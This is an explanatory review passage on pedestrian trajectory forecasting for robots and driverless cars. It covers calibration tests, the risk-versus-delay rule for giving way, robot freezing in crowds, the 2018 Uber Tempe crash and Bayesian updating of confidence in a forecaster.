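*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two forecasters of nearly identical design, Trajectron++ and HAICU, in a simulator whose road users react to the car. HAICU's eight-second forecasts were less accurate, with a best-of-five error of 5.70 metres against 4.71 for Trajectron++. But the car drove much better with HAICU, scoring 0.79 against 0.55 with Trajectron++.

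Shah and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.13 for both forecasters, which doesn't support their explanation that better calibration produced this result. HAICU did better on negative log-likelihood, a score that also improves when a forecaster puts small regions in the right places. The result is therefore good evidence that planners need more than an accurate average path, but weaker evidence that they need better calibration in particular.

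They also scaled the forecasters' covariances up and down before passing them to the planner. With HAICU, dividing by three raised the driving score from 0.73 to 0.77, and multiplying by five lowered it to 0.64. The smaller covariances let the car make more progress but reduced its average time to collision from 3.19 to 2.35 seconds, although both of those differences are small enough to be chance. Trajectron++ put its predicted regions in the wrong places, and no scaling brought its score above 0.58.

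The same study shows a weakness in the calibration test. A constant-velocity forecaster with a fixed, very small region had the lowest calibration error on the simulator's three-second forecasts (0.08, against 0.17 and 0.19). But its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was about 40, while the other two forecasters scored below zero. Many vehicles moved so steadily that they stayed inside the small region, but the rest could be a long way outside it. Because the test only counts misses, it treats a person ten centimetres outside the region the same as one five metres outside.

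Counting large errors can fill part of this gap. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026), a change to the training loss reduced the mean final error by about 9%, from 0.550 to 0.503 metres. The number of final errors above one metre fell further, by 20%, from 7,521 to 6,033.

### A forecaster designed to calibrate itself

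DD-MDN, the forecaster built by Hetzel and colleagues, trains its probability regions with negative log-likelihood and no extra calibration term. At each future step it outputs a mixture of several Gaussians, so it can place one region along the straight path and another around the corner instead of covering both with a single bell curve.

Hetzel and colleagues score reliability as a percentage, with 100% for perfect calibration. DD-MDN averaged 91.8% on the ETH and UCY data, compared with 84.4% and 85.9% for two leading accuracy-focused forecasters. On inD, another set of pedestrian recordings, it reached 98.3%, compared with 85.8% and 89.2% for two others. The comparison may be slightly unfair to forecasters that output only sample paths, because the researchers had to estimate those forecasters' probability regions from 10,000 samples. DD-MDN was also about as accurate as MoFlow on ETH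 and UCY, with a best-of-20 error of 0.19 metres.

The amount of training data seems to affect reliability a good deal. With larger versions of three datasets, each containing at least 40,000 examples, reliability reached 98.3%, 99.2% and 93.6%. Replacing the most elaborate part of the network, a diffusion model, with plain linear layers lowered these averages by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points, so most of the calibration did not depend on the diffusion model.

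This partly settles the disagreement about negative log-likelihood. Training with that loss can produce well-calibrated regions if the forecaster can represent several possible routes and has plenty of data. The loss from Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues looks more useful for forecasters limited to one Gaussian. A developer can also correct the regions after training by rescaling them on separate data, as *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* does.

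In crowded scenes, the regions DD-MDN predicts can be too broad, which could leave a robot's planner with no way through. Hetzel and colleagues did not test DD-MDN with a planner.

### Unfamiliar places and conditions

Most of these tests have used new people in familiar scenes. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also trained DSTIGCN on three of their datasets and tested it on the fourth. With standard training, its mean calibration error rose from 0.109 in familiar scenes to 0.196 in unfamiliar ones. With the new loss, it rose from 0.056 to 0.152, which is worse than standard training achieved in familiar scenes. On the Zara data, the error was higher with the new loss (0.144) than with standard training (0.103).

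With standard training, the mean displacement error rose only from 0.56 to 0.62 metres, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little sign that the stated confidence had become much less reliable. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that forecasters often overstate their uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in new or complicated ones.

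A forecaster's errors can stay almost the same in a new city. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a constant-velocity forecaster on vehicles, using a margin set from past errors to cover 90% of cases. Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the errors, with a 90th percentile of 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. But a margin set on vehicles driving straight covered only 66.9% of cases when tested on turning vehicles. A change of city would probably affect a learned forecaster more, since constant-velocity forecasts don't depend on training data from Boston.

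A forecaster's confidence would be more useful if it fell in unfamiliar conditions. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) compares scores for recognizing driving scenes from new cities or with rain, sleet or snow. Existing methods achieved between 51% and 57% on a scale where 50% is chance. This is partly to be expected, because much driving in a new city is ordinary, but a robot still cannot rely on those scores to detect that its surroundings have changed. Detecting a failing forecast during an encounter is a separate problem.

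Most of the evidence about weather concerns perception, the stage before forecasting. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026), rain degrades the camera's view and makes the positions of road edges and lane markings less certain. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested 3D object detectors and found that calibrating them after training worked on clean sensor data but barely improved their calibration on corrupted data.

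Al-Tawil and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks, ETH and UCY, come from overhead video, whereas a mobile robot has to estimate each person's position from its own noisy, forward-facing camera. A prediction region calibrated on clean overhead tracks does not account for that noise, which is present even in good weather. Developers therefore need to repeat the calibration test with tracks from the robot itself.

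### People near unfamiliar robots

Interaction-driven shift is hard to measure with the usual recordings. In *PeRoI*, Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025) counted the recorded paths in which a person responded to a robot. They found none among 750 in ETH and 28 among 1,786 in JRDB, which was recorded from a robot. Good calibration on ETH is therefore no evidence that a forecaster will be well calibrated around a robot.

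Researchers recorded pedestrians at two outdoor sites, first without a robot and then with one of three stationary robots or a moving one. Depending on the robot, 26% to 34% of people avoided it and about 2% to 8% approached it, while the rest walked on with little change. People avoided a stationary industrial base the most and approached it the least. They approached a four-legged robot the most, whether it was standing still or moving. A forecaster calibrated around one robot may therefore be wrong about how people behave around another.

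The dataset also leaves out some of the people a robot most needs to allow for. Agrawal and colleagues removed people who lingered or walked in circles and anyone moving faster than 2.7 m/s, which would exclude a running child. Most of the people they recorded were university students and staff.

Forecasts can also be less accurate on some streets than on others. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) uses recordings from Indian roads, on which existing methods for predicting whether a pedestrian would cross did up to 15% worse than on standard datasets. This drop in accuracy doesn't show how far off the methods' stated confidence was.

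### When the average hides a group

A forecaster can pass a calibration test overall and still be badly wrong about some people. Suppose 90% of a robot's encounters are with adults and 10% are with children, and that the forecaster's 95% regions hold adults 99% of the time. If the overall figure is exactly 95%, the figure for children, c, follows from:

0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × c = 95%

c = (95% − 89.1%) / 0.10 = 59%

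Children leave the predicted region in 41% of encounters, compared with 1% for adults. Children account for a tenth of the encounters but 82% of the misses, yet the overall score is perfect.

The new training loss does not prevent this. It compares the distribution of d² over all the pedestrians in a scene, so regions that are too large for some people can offset regions that are too small for others. Measurements of the turning vehicles show the same effect, as do those of patients in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), where a single margin for everyone covered some groups less often than intended. Giving each group its own margin corrected this by widening the margin for those groups.

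Coverage is harder to guarantee for small groups. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) proves a limit on how far coverage within a group can differ from the target. This limit is inversely proportional to the group's share of cases, so it is ten times looser for a group that makes up 10% of cases than for the whole population.

Neither Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues nor Hetzel and colleagues report separate calibration results for children or wheelchair users. There is some reason to expect a problem with children, because robots may detect them less reliably. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that their miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The missed pedestrians tended to appear smaller in the image. Any calibration test that uses the robot's own tracks also leaves out people the software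 never detects, so the result can look better than it should.

Wheelchair users may move differently from the people walking in the training data. They can turn on the spot or keep rolling after they stop pushing, and they may take a ramp where people on foot take the steps. It is an open question whether current forecasters are overconfident about wheelchair users, but developers could answer it by recording enough encounters with them.

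If 100 children all stay inside their forecast regions, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Supporting a stated probability of 99.9% that a child will stay inside the region would take about 3,000 independent encounters with children and no misses. If children make up a tenth of all encounters, the robot would have to meet about 30,000 people to encounter that many children.

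## When giving way is worth the delay

A well-calibrated forecast gives the robot the probability of a conflict. Whether that probability is high enough to justify giving way depends on how much harm a conflict would do and how much the robot loses by waiting.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the person enters the robot's path if the robot goes ahead. Let H be the average cost of the harm when that happens, and D the cost of the delay if the robot gives way. Going ahead costs p × H on average. Giving way costs D, assuming for now that it removes the risk. The robot should therefore give way when:

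p × H > D, which is the same as p > D/H

H is an average because many conflicts end harmlessly, with somebody stepping aside.

In the corridor, the forecast gave a 0.001 probability that the person would step into the robot's path. Suppose a delay counts as a loss of 1 and harm as a loss of 500. The robot should then give way only if that probability is above 1/500, or 0.002. Going ahead has an expected loss of 0.001 × 500 = 0.5, which is half the loss from giving way, so the robot goes ahead.

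Sometimes giving way leaves part of the risk in place or creates a new one. If R is the average harm that still occurs when the robot gives way, the robot should do so when p × H > D + R. When a robot meets a walker who never stops in a corridor wide enough for only one person, R is nearly as large as p × H, so stopping achieves little.

### Doubt about the forecaster

The figure of 0.001 is only right if the forecaster suits the situation. Let q be the probability that it is out of its depth, perhaps because the corridor has a second door that is missing from its model. Suppose that in such cases the person enters the robot's path with probability 0.2. The total risk is:

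p = (1 − q) × 0.001 + q × 0.2

If q is 2%, this comes to 0.00098 + 0.004 = 0.00498, or about 0.005. That is two and a half times the threshold, so the robot should give way. The decision flips where the total risk equals 0.002:

q = (0.002 − 0.001) / (0.2 − 0.001) ≈ 0.005

A 0.5% chance that the forecaster is out of its depth is therefore enough to change the decision.

At q = 2%, about 80% of the risk comes from cases where the forecaster fails. Improving the forecaster in familiar situations would barely help, because even a forecast of zero risk would leave a risk of 0.004. Once q exceeds 1%, no forecast, however confident, can justify going ahead at these costs.

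The 2% and the 0.2 are invented, and a developer would struggle to measure them separately. The developer could more easily collect all the encounters in which the forecast gave about 0.001 and count how often the person entered the path. If nobody did in about 1,500 encounters, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.002. But even if the forecast of 0.001 were exactly right, someone would probably enter the path once or twice in that many encounters, so a realistic test would need several times more.

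Such a count also gives only an average over the places where the developer collected it. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the company's cars keep meeting situations they have no prepared response for as it expands across 15 US cities. But a robot that assumed a constant q of 2%, and a constant 0.2 chance of conflict when the forecaster fails, would give way to everybody it met. A useful robot has to vary both numbers. It should lower the chance of conflict towards zero for someone too far away to reach its path, and raise q when there are signs that the forecaster is failing.

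### Who sets the cost of harm

If each delay lasts three seconds, setting the harm of a conflict, H, at 500 delays treats it as equal to losing 25 minutes of the robot's time. If H were 5,000, the threshold would be 0.0002, and the robot would give way even if nobody doubted the forecaster. The choice of H therefore largely determines whether the robot gives way.

The robot's operator has an incentive to choose a low value, because the operator saves time while the pedestrian suffers the injury. In the review *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) model a vehicle and a pedestrian competing for the same space. Whichever would lose more in a crash gives way more often. They point out that buying a large, heavy car can therefore be rational for a driver in a hurry. If each side counted only its own losses, pedestrians would do most of the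 waiting.

People's choices can suggest how bad they consider a harm to be, but the answer depends heavily on the setting. When Camara and Fox's participants walked towards each other in a laboratory, their behaviour implied that a collision was about as bad as losing three seconds. The researchers think these participants treated the task as a competition in a place where nothing bad would happen. In virtual reality, with a car approaching, participants' behaviour implied that almost no saving of time was worth a collision, and neither estimate would be sensible to use in a delivery robot.

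People also disagree about what counts as harm. In *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, Maxwell (2026) reports that a driverless car stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of a two-year-old who had fallen in a San Francisco crosswalk. Her father says the car nearly ran her over, but Waymo says it would not have hit her. Both could be right about the distances, but a rule that gives no weight to frightening people would count this encounter as a complete success.

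A more basic objection is that nobody should trade injury against time, particularly when the person at risk never agreed to the trade and gains nothing from the delivery. This objection is strong for a robot carrying sandwiches, but refusing any trade makes H infinite and the threshold zero. Because a Gaussian forecast gives every position some probability, the robot could then never move near people.

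Designers who do use an infinite penalty avoid this problem by limiting what they assume a person can do. The planner in Lo, Fernandez and colleagues' *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces* gives a collision an infinite penalty, but assumes that a pedestrian's speed will change by no more than 0.7 m/s² from normal walking. It does not guard against someone who lunges faster than that. Choosing the limit still means trading injury against time, although less visibly.

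A planner can instead use a fixed cap on risk, which doesn't require assigning a cost to an injury. It discards every movement whose probability of collision exceeds the cap and picks the most efficient of the rest. Fisac and colleagues used such a cap, set at 1%, for their drone. If the costs of delay and harm never change, a cap of 0.002 gives the same decisions as the cost rule in the corridor. But if the robot is running late and the cost of delay rises from 1 to 5, the cost rule raises the threshold to 0.01, so the robot goes ahead at a risk of 0.005, while under the cap it still gives way.

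That makes a cap easier to defend to the person in the corridor and easier for an outsider to check. But a robot with a 1% cap would accept a risk of 0.9% even if waiting a tenth of a second would almost eliminate it. A cap on each encounter also does not limit the total risk, which grows with the number of people the robot meets. A sensible design would first apply a cap set by someone other than the operator, then choose among the movements that pass by weighing risk against delay.

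### Slowing early

The robot can also slow down and decide later. Suppose the corridor robot is 3 metres from the place where the person might step out. At 1 m/s it needs 0.35 metres to stop, so it has 2.65 seconds to decide. At 0.7 m/s it needs 0.19 metres, so it has 4.01 seconds.

Slowing down therefore gives the robot another 1.36 seconds of observation, enough for about four more forecasts at three per second. In that time the person walks 1.9 metres, which will usually show whether they are turning towards the robot. Slowing down delays the robot's arrival by 1.3 seconds.

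Suppose this smaller delay costs 0.4, and that the extra observations reveal 90% of conflicts in time for the robot to stop. Suppose also that the robot stops unnecessarily in 5% of encounters, adding 0.05 to the average cost. With the total risk at 0.00498, the three choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Delay | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 0 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
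| Stop now | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow down, and stop if necessary | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Slowing down does better than stopping as long as the observations reveal at least 78% of conflicts. It will do worse when the person is out of sight behind a door or trips at the last moment, and it can do worse if people take the lower speed as an invitation to cross. A slower robot also hits less hard, a benefit the table leaves out. At 0.7 m/s, it has about half the kinetic energy it has at 1 m/s.

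Lo and colleagues tested a planner like this. It uses an ordinary forecast for most of the movement and assumes people will move in the worst possible way only at the moment a collision could happen. It looks about four seconds ahead, so it can adjust early to avoid a dangerous position. When a conflict remains possible, it slows to 0.3 m/s instead of stopping, on the grounds that people can easily avoid something that slow.

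In 20 simulated crossings with four agents, including the robot, a planner that always planned for the worst case lost 4.95 seconds per crossing, compared with 3.22 for the new planner. A third planner, which relied on its forecast and a last-moment safety check, lost 3.35 seconds. Twenty trials are too few to distinguish 3.35 from 3.22, but the new planner made 55% fewer unexpected drops to the safety speed than the third. A planner that relied on its forecast without any safety check collided in 70% of trials.

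None of the three planners with a safety check had a collision, but this is less impressive given how Lo and colleagues defined one. They counted a collision only when the robot was within 0.8 metres of a person and moving faster than 0.3 m/s, so a robot at its safety speed could touch someone without it counting. The pedestrians were also simulated, although the researchers based their behaviour on observations of people around a real robot in a public atrium.

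Those pedestrians did show that a wrong forecast delayed the robot by about a second when it slowed in time. The planner expected everyone to share the work of avoiding each other. In 100 crossings with one pedestrian of each type, the robot lost an average of 0.66 seconds to people who did share it, 1.09 to overcautious people and 1.60 to people who pushed in front.

### Freezing

A robot that gives way too readily may freeze, which means it stops moving because every available path looks too risky. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause named this problem in 2010, and Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) sets out the argument in full.

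One reason a planner may find no way through is that uncertainty grows with each step of the forecast. A simple tracker that assumes constant velocity adds a little more randomness for every step it looks ahead. If the standard deviation reaches 1.5 metres, the region with a 90% chance of containing the person has a radius of 3.2 metres, which fills most corridors. Several such regions together block every route.

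Trautman argues that a narrower forecast cannot solve the problem in a dense crowd. Even if the robot knew exactly where everybody would walk in its absence, their paths would take up floor space, and its best remaining route would get worse as the number of people grew. If three people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, a perfect forecast of this kind shows no gap, although they would probably move apart to let it through.

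People get through crowds because they make room for each other, so Trautman has the planner forecast everyone's path jointly with the robot's own. It starts with a separate probability distribution for each path and multiplies them together. It then multiplies the result by a factor for every pair, at every time step:

1 − α × exp(−d²/(2h²))

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how close they can comfortably get, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls to 1 − α (0.01 if α is 0.99) when they are in the same place. This makes combinations of paths in which two people meet very improbable. The planner looks for the most probable combination, and the robot follows its own path in that combination.

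Trautman tested this over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, using overhead cameras to track the diners. A planner that forecast people separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best joint planner. At close to one person per square metre, the joint planner did about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely. The separate planner was unsafe partly because its caution led it to take long evasive routes. In one run the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

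This is good evidence for joint forecasts in crowds that dense. The theoretical argument shows that the robot's best route gets worse as people fill the space, but not how many people it takes to make the robot freeze, which limits how far the argument generalizes. With one person in a corridor, for example, the robot can wait three seconds.

Joint forecasts still assume that people will make room, but in Stratton and colleagues' experiment people did so less than the robot did. Trautman's answer is that as the robot approaches somebody who is not making room, its observations outweigh the assumption and change the forecast. That only helps if the robot still has space to stop when the forecast changes, so a robot that relies on cooperation needs to approach slowly.

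In *Move Beyond Trajectories*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues also treat linking the forecast to the robot's own plan as necessary for cooperative avoidance. They warn that failing to cooperate can make a robot overcautious or overaggressive.

The cost rule can also make a robot freeze. It weighs the risk against a single delay, but beside a busy doorway the next person arrives as soon as the last has gone. Waiting then delays the robot and barely reduces the risk, so in the longer version of the rule, R is almost as large as p × H. In that situation, creeping forward slowly enough for people to walk around the robot is probably better than waiting for a gap.

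### Pedestrians who expect the car to stop

A vehicle that always gives way may also change how people behave. A pedestrian at the kerb weighs a delay against a collision, just as the robot does. Stepping out is worthwhile for the pedestrian if the probability that the car will fail to stop is lower than the harm of waiting divided by the harm of being hit.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) compares the encounter between a pedestrian and a car to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually let cars go first, even when pedestrians have priority, because a collision would harm them far more and the driver may be drunk or distracted. Pedestrians who know that a driverless car is neither drunk nor distracted can cross whenever it has enough room to brake, and in a dense city centre the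 cars may hardly move.

Camara and Fox turn the idea into a game with several rounds. A car and a pedestrian approach the same square, and in each round both simultaneously choose to advance one square or two. Slowing down loses time, but arriving together is far worse. The researchers solve the game backwards from its possible endings, giving each position the value of the best play that can follow from it. As the two get closer without either gaining an advantage, each becomes more likely to slow down.

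In this model, a car that always gives way makes no progress against pedestrians who play well, so a car that plays well sometimes refuses to give way and, much more rarely, crashes. In a single-round version of the game, if a pedestrian regards being hit as 100,000 times worse than waiting, the car needs to go ahead only once in 100,000 encounters for the threat to work.

Camara and Fox reject deliberate crashes as unethical. They discuss milder penalties, such as sounding the horn, spraying water, or driving close enough to make the pedestrian uncomfortable. Driving that close seems a poor choice, because it reduces the distance that protects people when the forecast is wrong. The model leaves out steering and any communication other than speed.

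The evidence that pedestrians exploit cautious vehicles is weak. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire, a video analysis and Millard-Ball's model as evidence that they may. But a questionnaire records what people expect to do, and a model's prediction needs independent confirmation. The virtual-reality results suggest otherwise, since participants cared far more about avoiding a collision than about saving time.

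Carscoops' *PSA*, published in September 2026, describes a video of a man who hid behind a pole and jumped into the street in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a driverless taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. He then ran alongside the car, stepped out again, and appeared to make two similar attempts later. The car stopped every time, and a driver stuck behind it had to change lanes. This shows that someone can hold up a driverless car at will, but one man looking for a reaction is weak evidence of how ordinary pedestrians behave. Counting how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars at the same crossings would directly test whether they do it more often when the car is driverless.

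Even if Millard-Ball is right, the result is not obviously bad. When a car gives way, the pedestrian saves the time that the passenger loses, so a fair value of D would be the passenger's loss minus the pedestrian's saving. Millard-Ball says city planners could respond either by protecting traffic speeds with fences and stricter enforcement or by taking the opportunity to build streets around people on foot.

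### Blocked roads and hard braking

A stationary vehicle can cause other people much more trouble than a short delay. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that a December blackout in San Francisco left more than 60 Waymo cars stuck, some of them blocking emergency crews. Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, cites a New York Times report that Waymo cars blocked intersections in the city after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, trapping some people behind them for over three hours. According to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*, the US road-safety regulator has documented a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.

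These reports show that D can grow quickly with time. A three-second wait does almost no harm, but a car that blocks an ambulance may cause a death. None of the reports attributes a blockage to a forecast about a pedestrian, so they don't show that giving way to people causes such problems.

Staying still can also injure someone directly. KQED reports that in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a Waymo car stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. It stayed there until emergency services lifted one side of the car. A vehicle that always treats stopping as safe cannot deal with this situation.

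Hard braking endangers people inside the car and behind it. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres in Waymo and Zoox cars have injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Unexpected braking may explain some of these, but the report doesn't give their causes, and cars with human drivers get rear-ended too.

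The longer version of the rule can include this danger. For a car with the corridor robot's loss values and a risk of 0.005, going ahead has an expected loss of about 2.5. If braking hard carries a 1% chance of a rear-end collision with a loss of 100, giving way has an expected loss of 1 + 1 = 2 and is still the better choice. At a 2% chance, that rises to 3, and going ahead becomes the better choice. Braking gently and early avoids most of this problem, because the driver behind has time to react.

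### The Tempe collision

Uber's engineers built a delay into the software because they were worried about unnecessary braking. The NTSB report describes a crash involving one of the company's test cars, a modified Volvo, in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

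The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her until the end. But it kept changing its classification of what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
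| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. This left it with only one position, and even a constant-velocity forecast needs two to calculate a speed, so it usually forecast that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to record more positions, it forecast that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle usually would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and NTSB investigators found that its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

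Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, every forecast placed her outside the car's path, but the repeated changes were a sign that the software couldn't handle the situation. In terms of the rule, p was close to zero in each forecast while q was high and rising. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds beforehand, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding the software's braking limits.

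Those limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this began. Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres.

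The emergency began 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the plan to steer around the woman no longer worked. The car then suppressed its response for one second, during which it travelled almost 19 metres. By then it could not avoid her within its limits, and its design did not allow it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

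If the car had instead braked at 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency, ignoring the limit on jerk, it would have reached the same point at about 17 mph. It would also have arrived nearly half a second later, giving the woman more time to get out of the way.

Volvo's simulations suggest this extra time matters. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off, because Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the emergency braking on. In 17, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

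Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. Its cars had been hit from behind 25 times, and a system that braked hard whenever a classification changed would have caused more such crashes. But the suppression applied to every emergency, regardless of how likely or serious the collision would be. It also came when waiting for better information meant losing the last chance to act on it. Easing off the accelerator when the classifications began to alternate, nearly four seconds before the impact, would have done little harm if the alarm had been false.

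The NTSB also blamed the operator's inattention and Uber's poor safety culture, and noted that the woman's crossing violated Arizona law. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can no longer avoid a collision. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while the car drives itself.

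## Detecting during an encounter that the forecast is failing

Calibration tests measure how often a forecaster has been right in the past, but the robot must also check whether the forecast is right for the person now approaching. The most direct evidence is what that person does next. If the forecaster predicted that the person would walk straight ahead and they step sideways, the software can lower its confidence in the forecaster and make the robot give way sooner. Uber's software had similar evidence in Tempe, where its classifications kept changing, but it had no way to use that evidence.

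### Each step as evidence about the model

Fisac and colleagues start from a goal-seeking forecaster, which assumes that people favour steps that take them efficiently to some destination. Let x be the person's position, u a possible next step and g the supposed destination. The software scores each step by the length of the route it leads to, with a minus sign so that shorter routes score higher:

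Q(x, u) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖

The first term is the length of the step, and the second is the distance that remains after it. The probability of each step is then:

P(u | x, β) = e^(β·Q(x, u)) / Σ e^(β·Q(x, u′))

The sum runs over every step u′ the person could take. The parameter β sets how strongly the person favours the better steps. When β is zero, all steps are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best step approaches 100%.

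Suppose someone heading for a distant destination at 1.4 m/s moves 0.28 metres every 0.2 seconds, in one of eight directions. With β = 15 and distances in metres, the formula gives straight ahead a probability of 62%, each forward diagonal 18% and each sidestep about 1%. With β = 0, all eight directions are equally likely, at 12.5% each.

Fisac and colleagues treat β, which researchers usually call the person's rationality, as a measure of confidence in the robot's own model. A low β then means only that the model doesn't explain the person's movement. For example, the person may be sensibly walking around a coffee spill that the software hasn't detected. The method's main attraction is that the software doesn't need to find out why the model fails.

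Since β is unknown, the software keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten possible values. After every observed step it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = P(u | x, β) × b(β) / Σ P(u | x, β′) × b(β′)

The forecaster raises the probability of the β values under which the observed step was likely and lowers the probability of the others. It then predicts the person's path under each value and averages the predictions, weighted by these probabilities. While the person heads for the destination, high values have most of the probability and the forecast stays narrow. When the person stops heading there, the probability shifts to low values and the forecast spreads in all directions. Because the planner caps collision risk at 1%, a wider forecast makes the robot keep further away.

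The software can also keep a probability for every combination of β and destination. If a person then turns from one listed destination towards another, the forecast changes direction without confidence falling much. Confidence falls when the person's movement doesn't fit any listed destination.

### Two sidesteps in the corridor

Suppose the corridor robot's software considers only two possibilities: the model holds (β = 15) or it does not (β = 0). Trust, the probability that the model holds, starts at 95%. The person then steps sideways towards the robot's path, which has a probability of 0.01 if the model holds and 0.125 if it does not:

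trust = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.125) ≈ 60%

After a second sidestep:

trust = (0.60 × 0.01) / (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.125) ≈ 11%

The two observations take 0.4 seconds, during which the person covers 0.56 metres. The robot then takes 0.6 seconds to stop and travels 0.35 metres, while the person covers another 0.84 metres. Someone who turns from less than 1.4 metres away can therefore be in the robot's path before it has stopped.

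A planner can act before its trust in the forecaster collapses. With the penalties used earlier for the corridor, a 0.5% chance that the forecaster couldn't handle the situation justified giving way, so a robot with 95% trust should already have slowed down. Even if trust started at 99.9%, one sidestep would lower it to 98.8%, and the robot should then give way.

Reacting to a single sidestep towards the robot causes false alarms. Even when the model is accurate, a person sidesteps towards the robot in one observation out of 100, or about once every 20 seconds of walking. Waiting for two sidesteps in a row makes false alarms about 100 times rarer but delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds.

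A long stretch of predictable walking can also make the software slow to react. Each step straight ahead is about five times as likely under β = 15 as under β = 0. After ten of them, trust is so close to 100% that it would take eight sidesteps in a row, lasting 1.6 seconds, to bring it below half. To prevent this, Fisac and colleagues adjust the probabilities between observations, moving them slightly towards equality so that older evidence counts for less. In the example, moving them a tenth of the way each time would keep trust at or below 95% before each new observation.

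The widened forecast can underestimate how soon a purposeful person will arrive. With β = 0, the model gives every step a random direction, so after 4.8 seconds its 90% region extends only about 2.1 metres from where the person started. Someone who has chosen a new destination could be 6.7 metres away by then. Starting each new forecast from the person's latest position corrects much of this error, but the forecast can still be too slow.

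### The replayed walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups. They replayed each walk with a simulated quadcopter (a small four-rotor drone) crossing the same space at up to 0.25 m/s. For comparison, they also ran the drone with β fixed at 10 (high confidence) and at 0.05 (low confidence).

In the first set-up, people walked straight to a destination that was in the drone's model. All three versions of the drone kept similar distances from the person and took similar times, although the researchers had expected the low-confidence version to be less efficient.

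The second set-up added a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. The drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal faster than the two drones with fixed β, which both came closer to the person. This is surprising for the low-confidence drone, whose forecast was the most spread out. It may have come closer because a nearly random forecast expects people to stay near where they are.

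In the third set-up, people walked to two known destinations and then back to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of destinations. The three versions kept similar distances, but the drone that updated β finished several seconds sooner. The method improved safety in one set-up and speed in two, with no clear loss in the first. Sixteen walks in each set-up are too few to show how often the method would prevent a rare collision.

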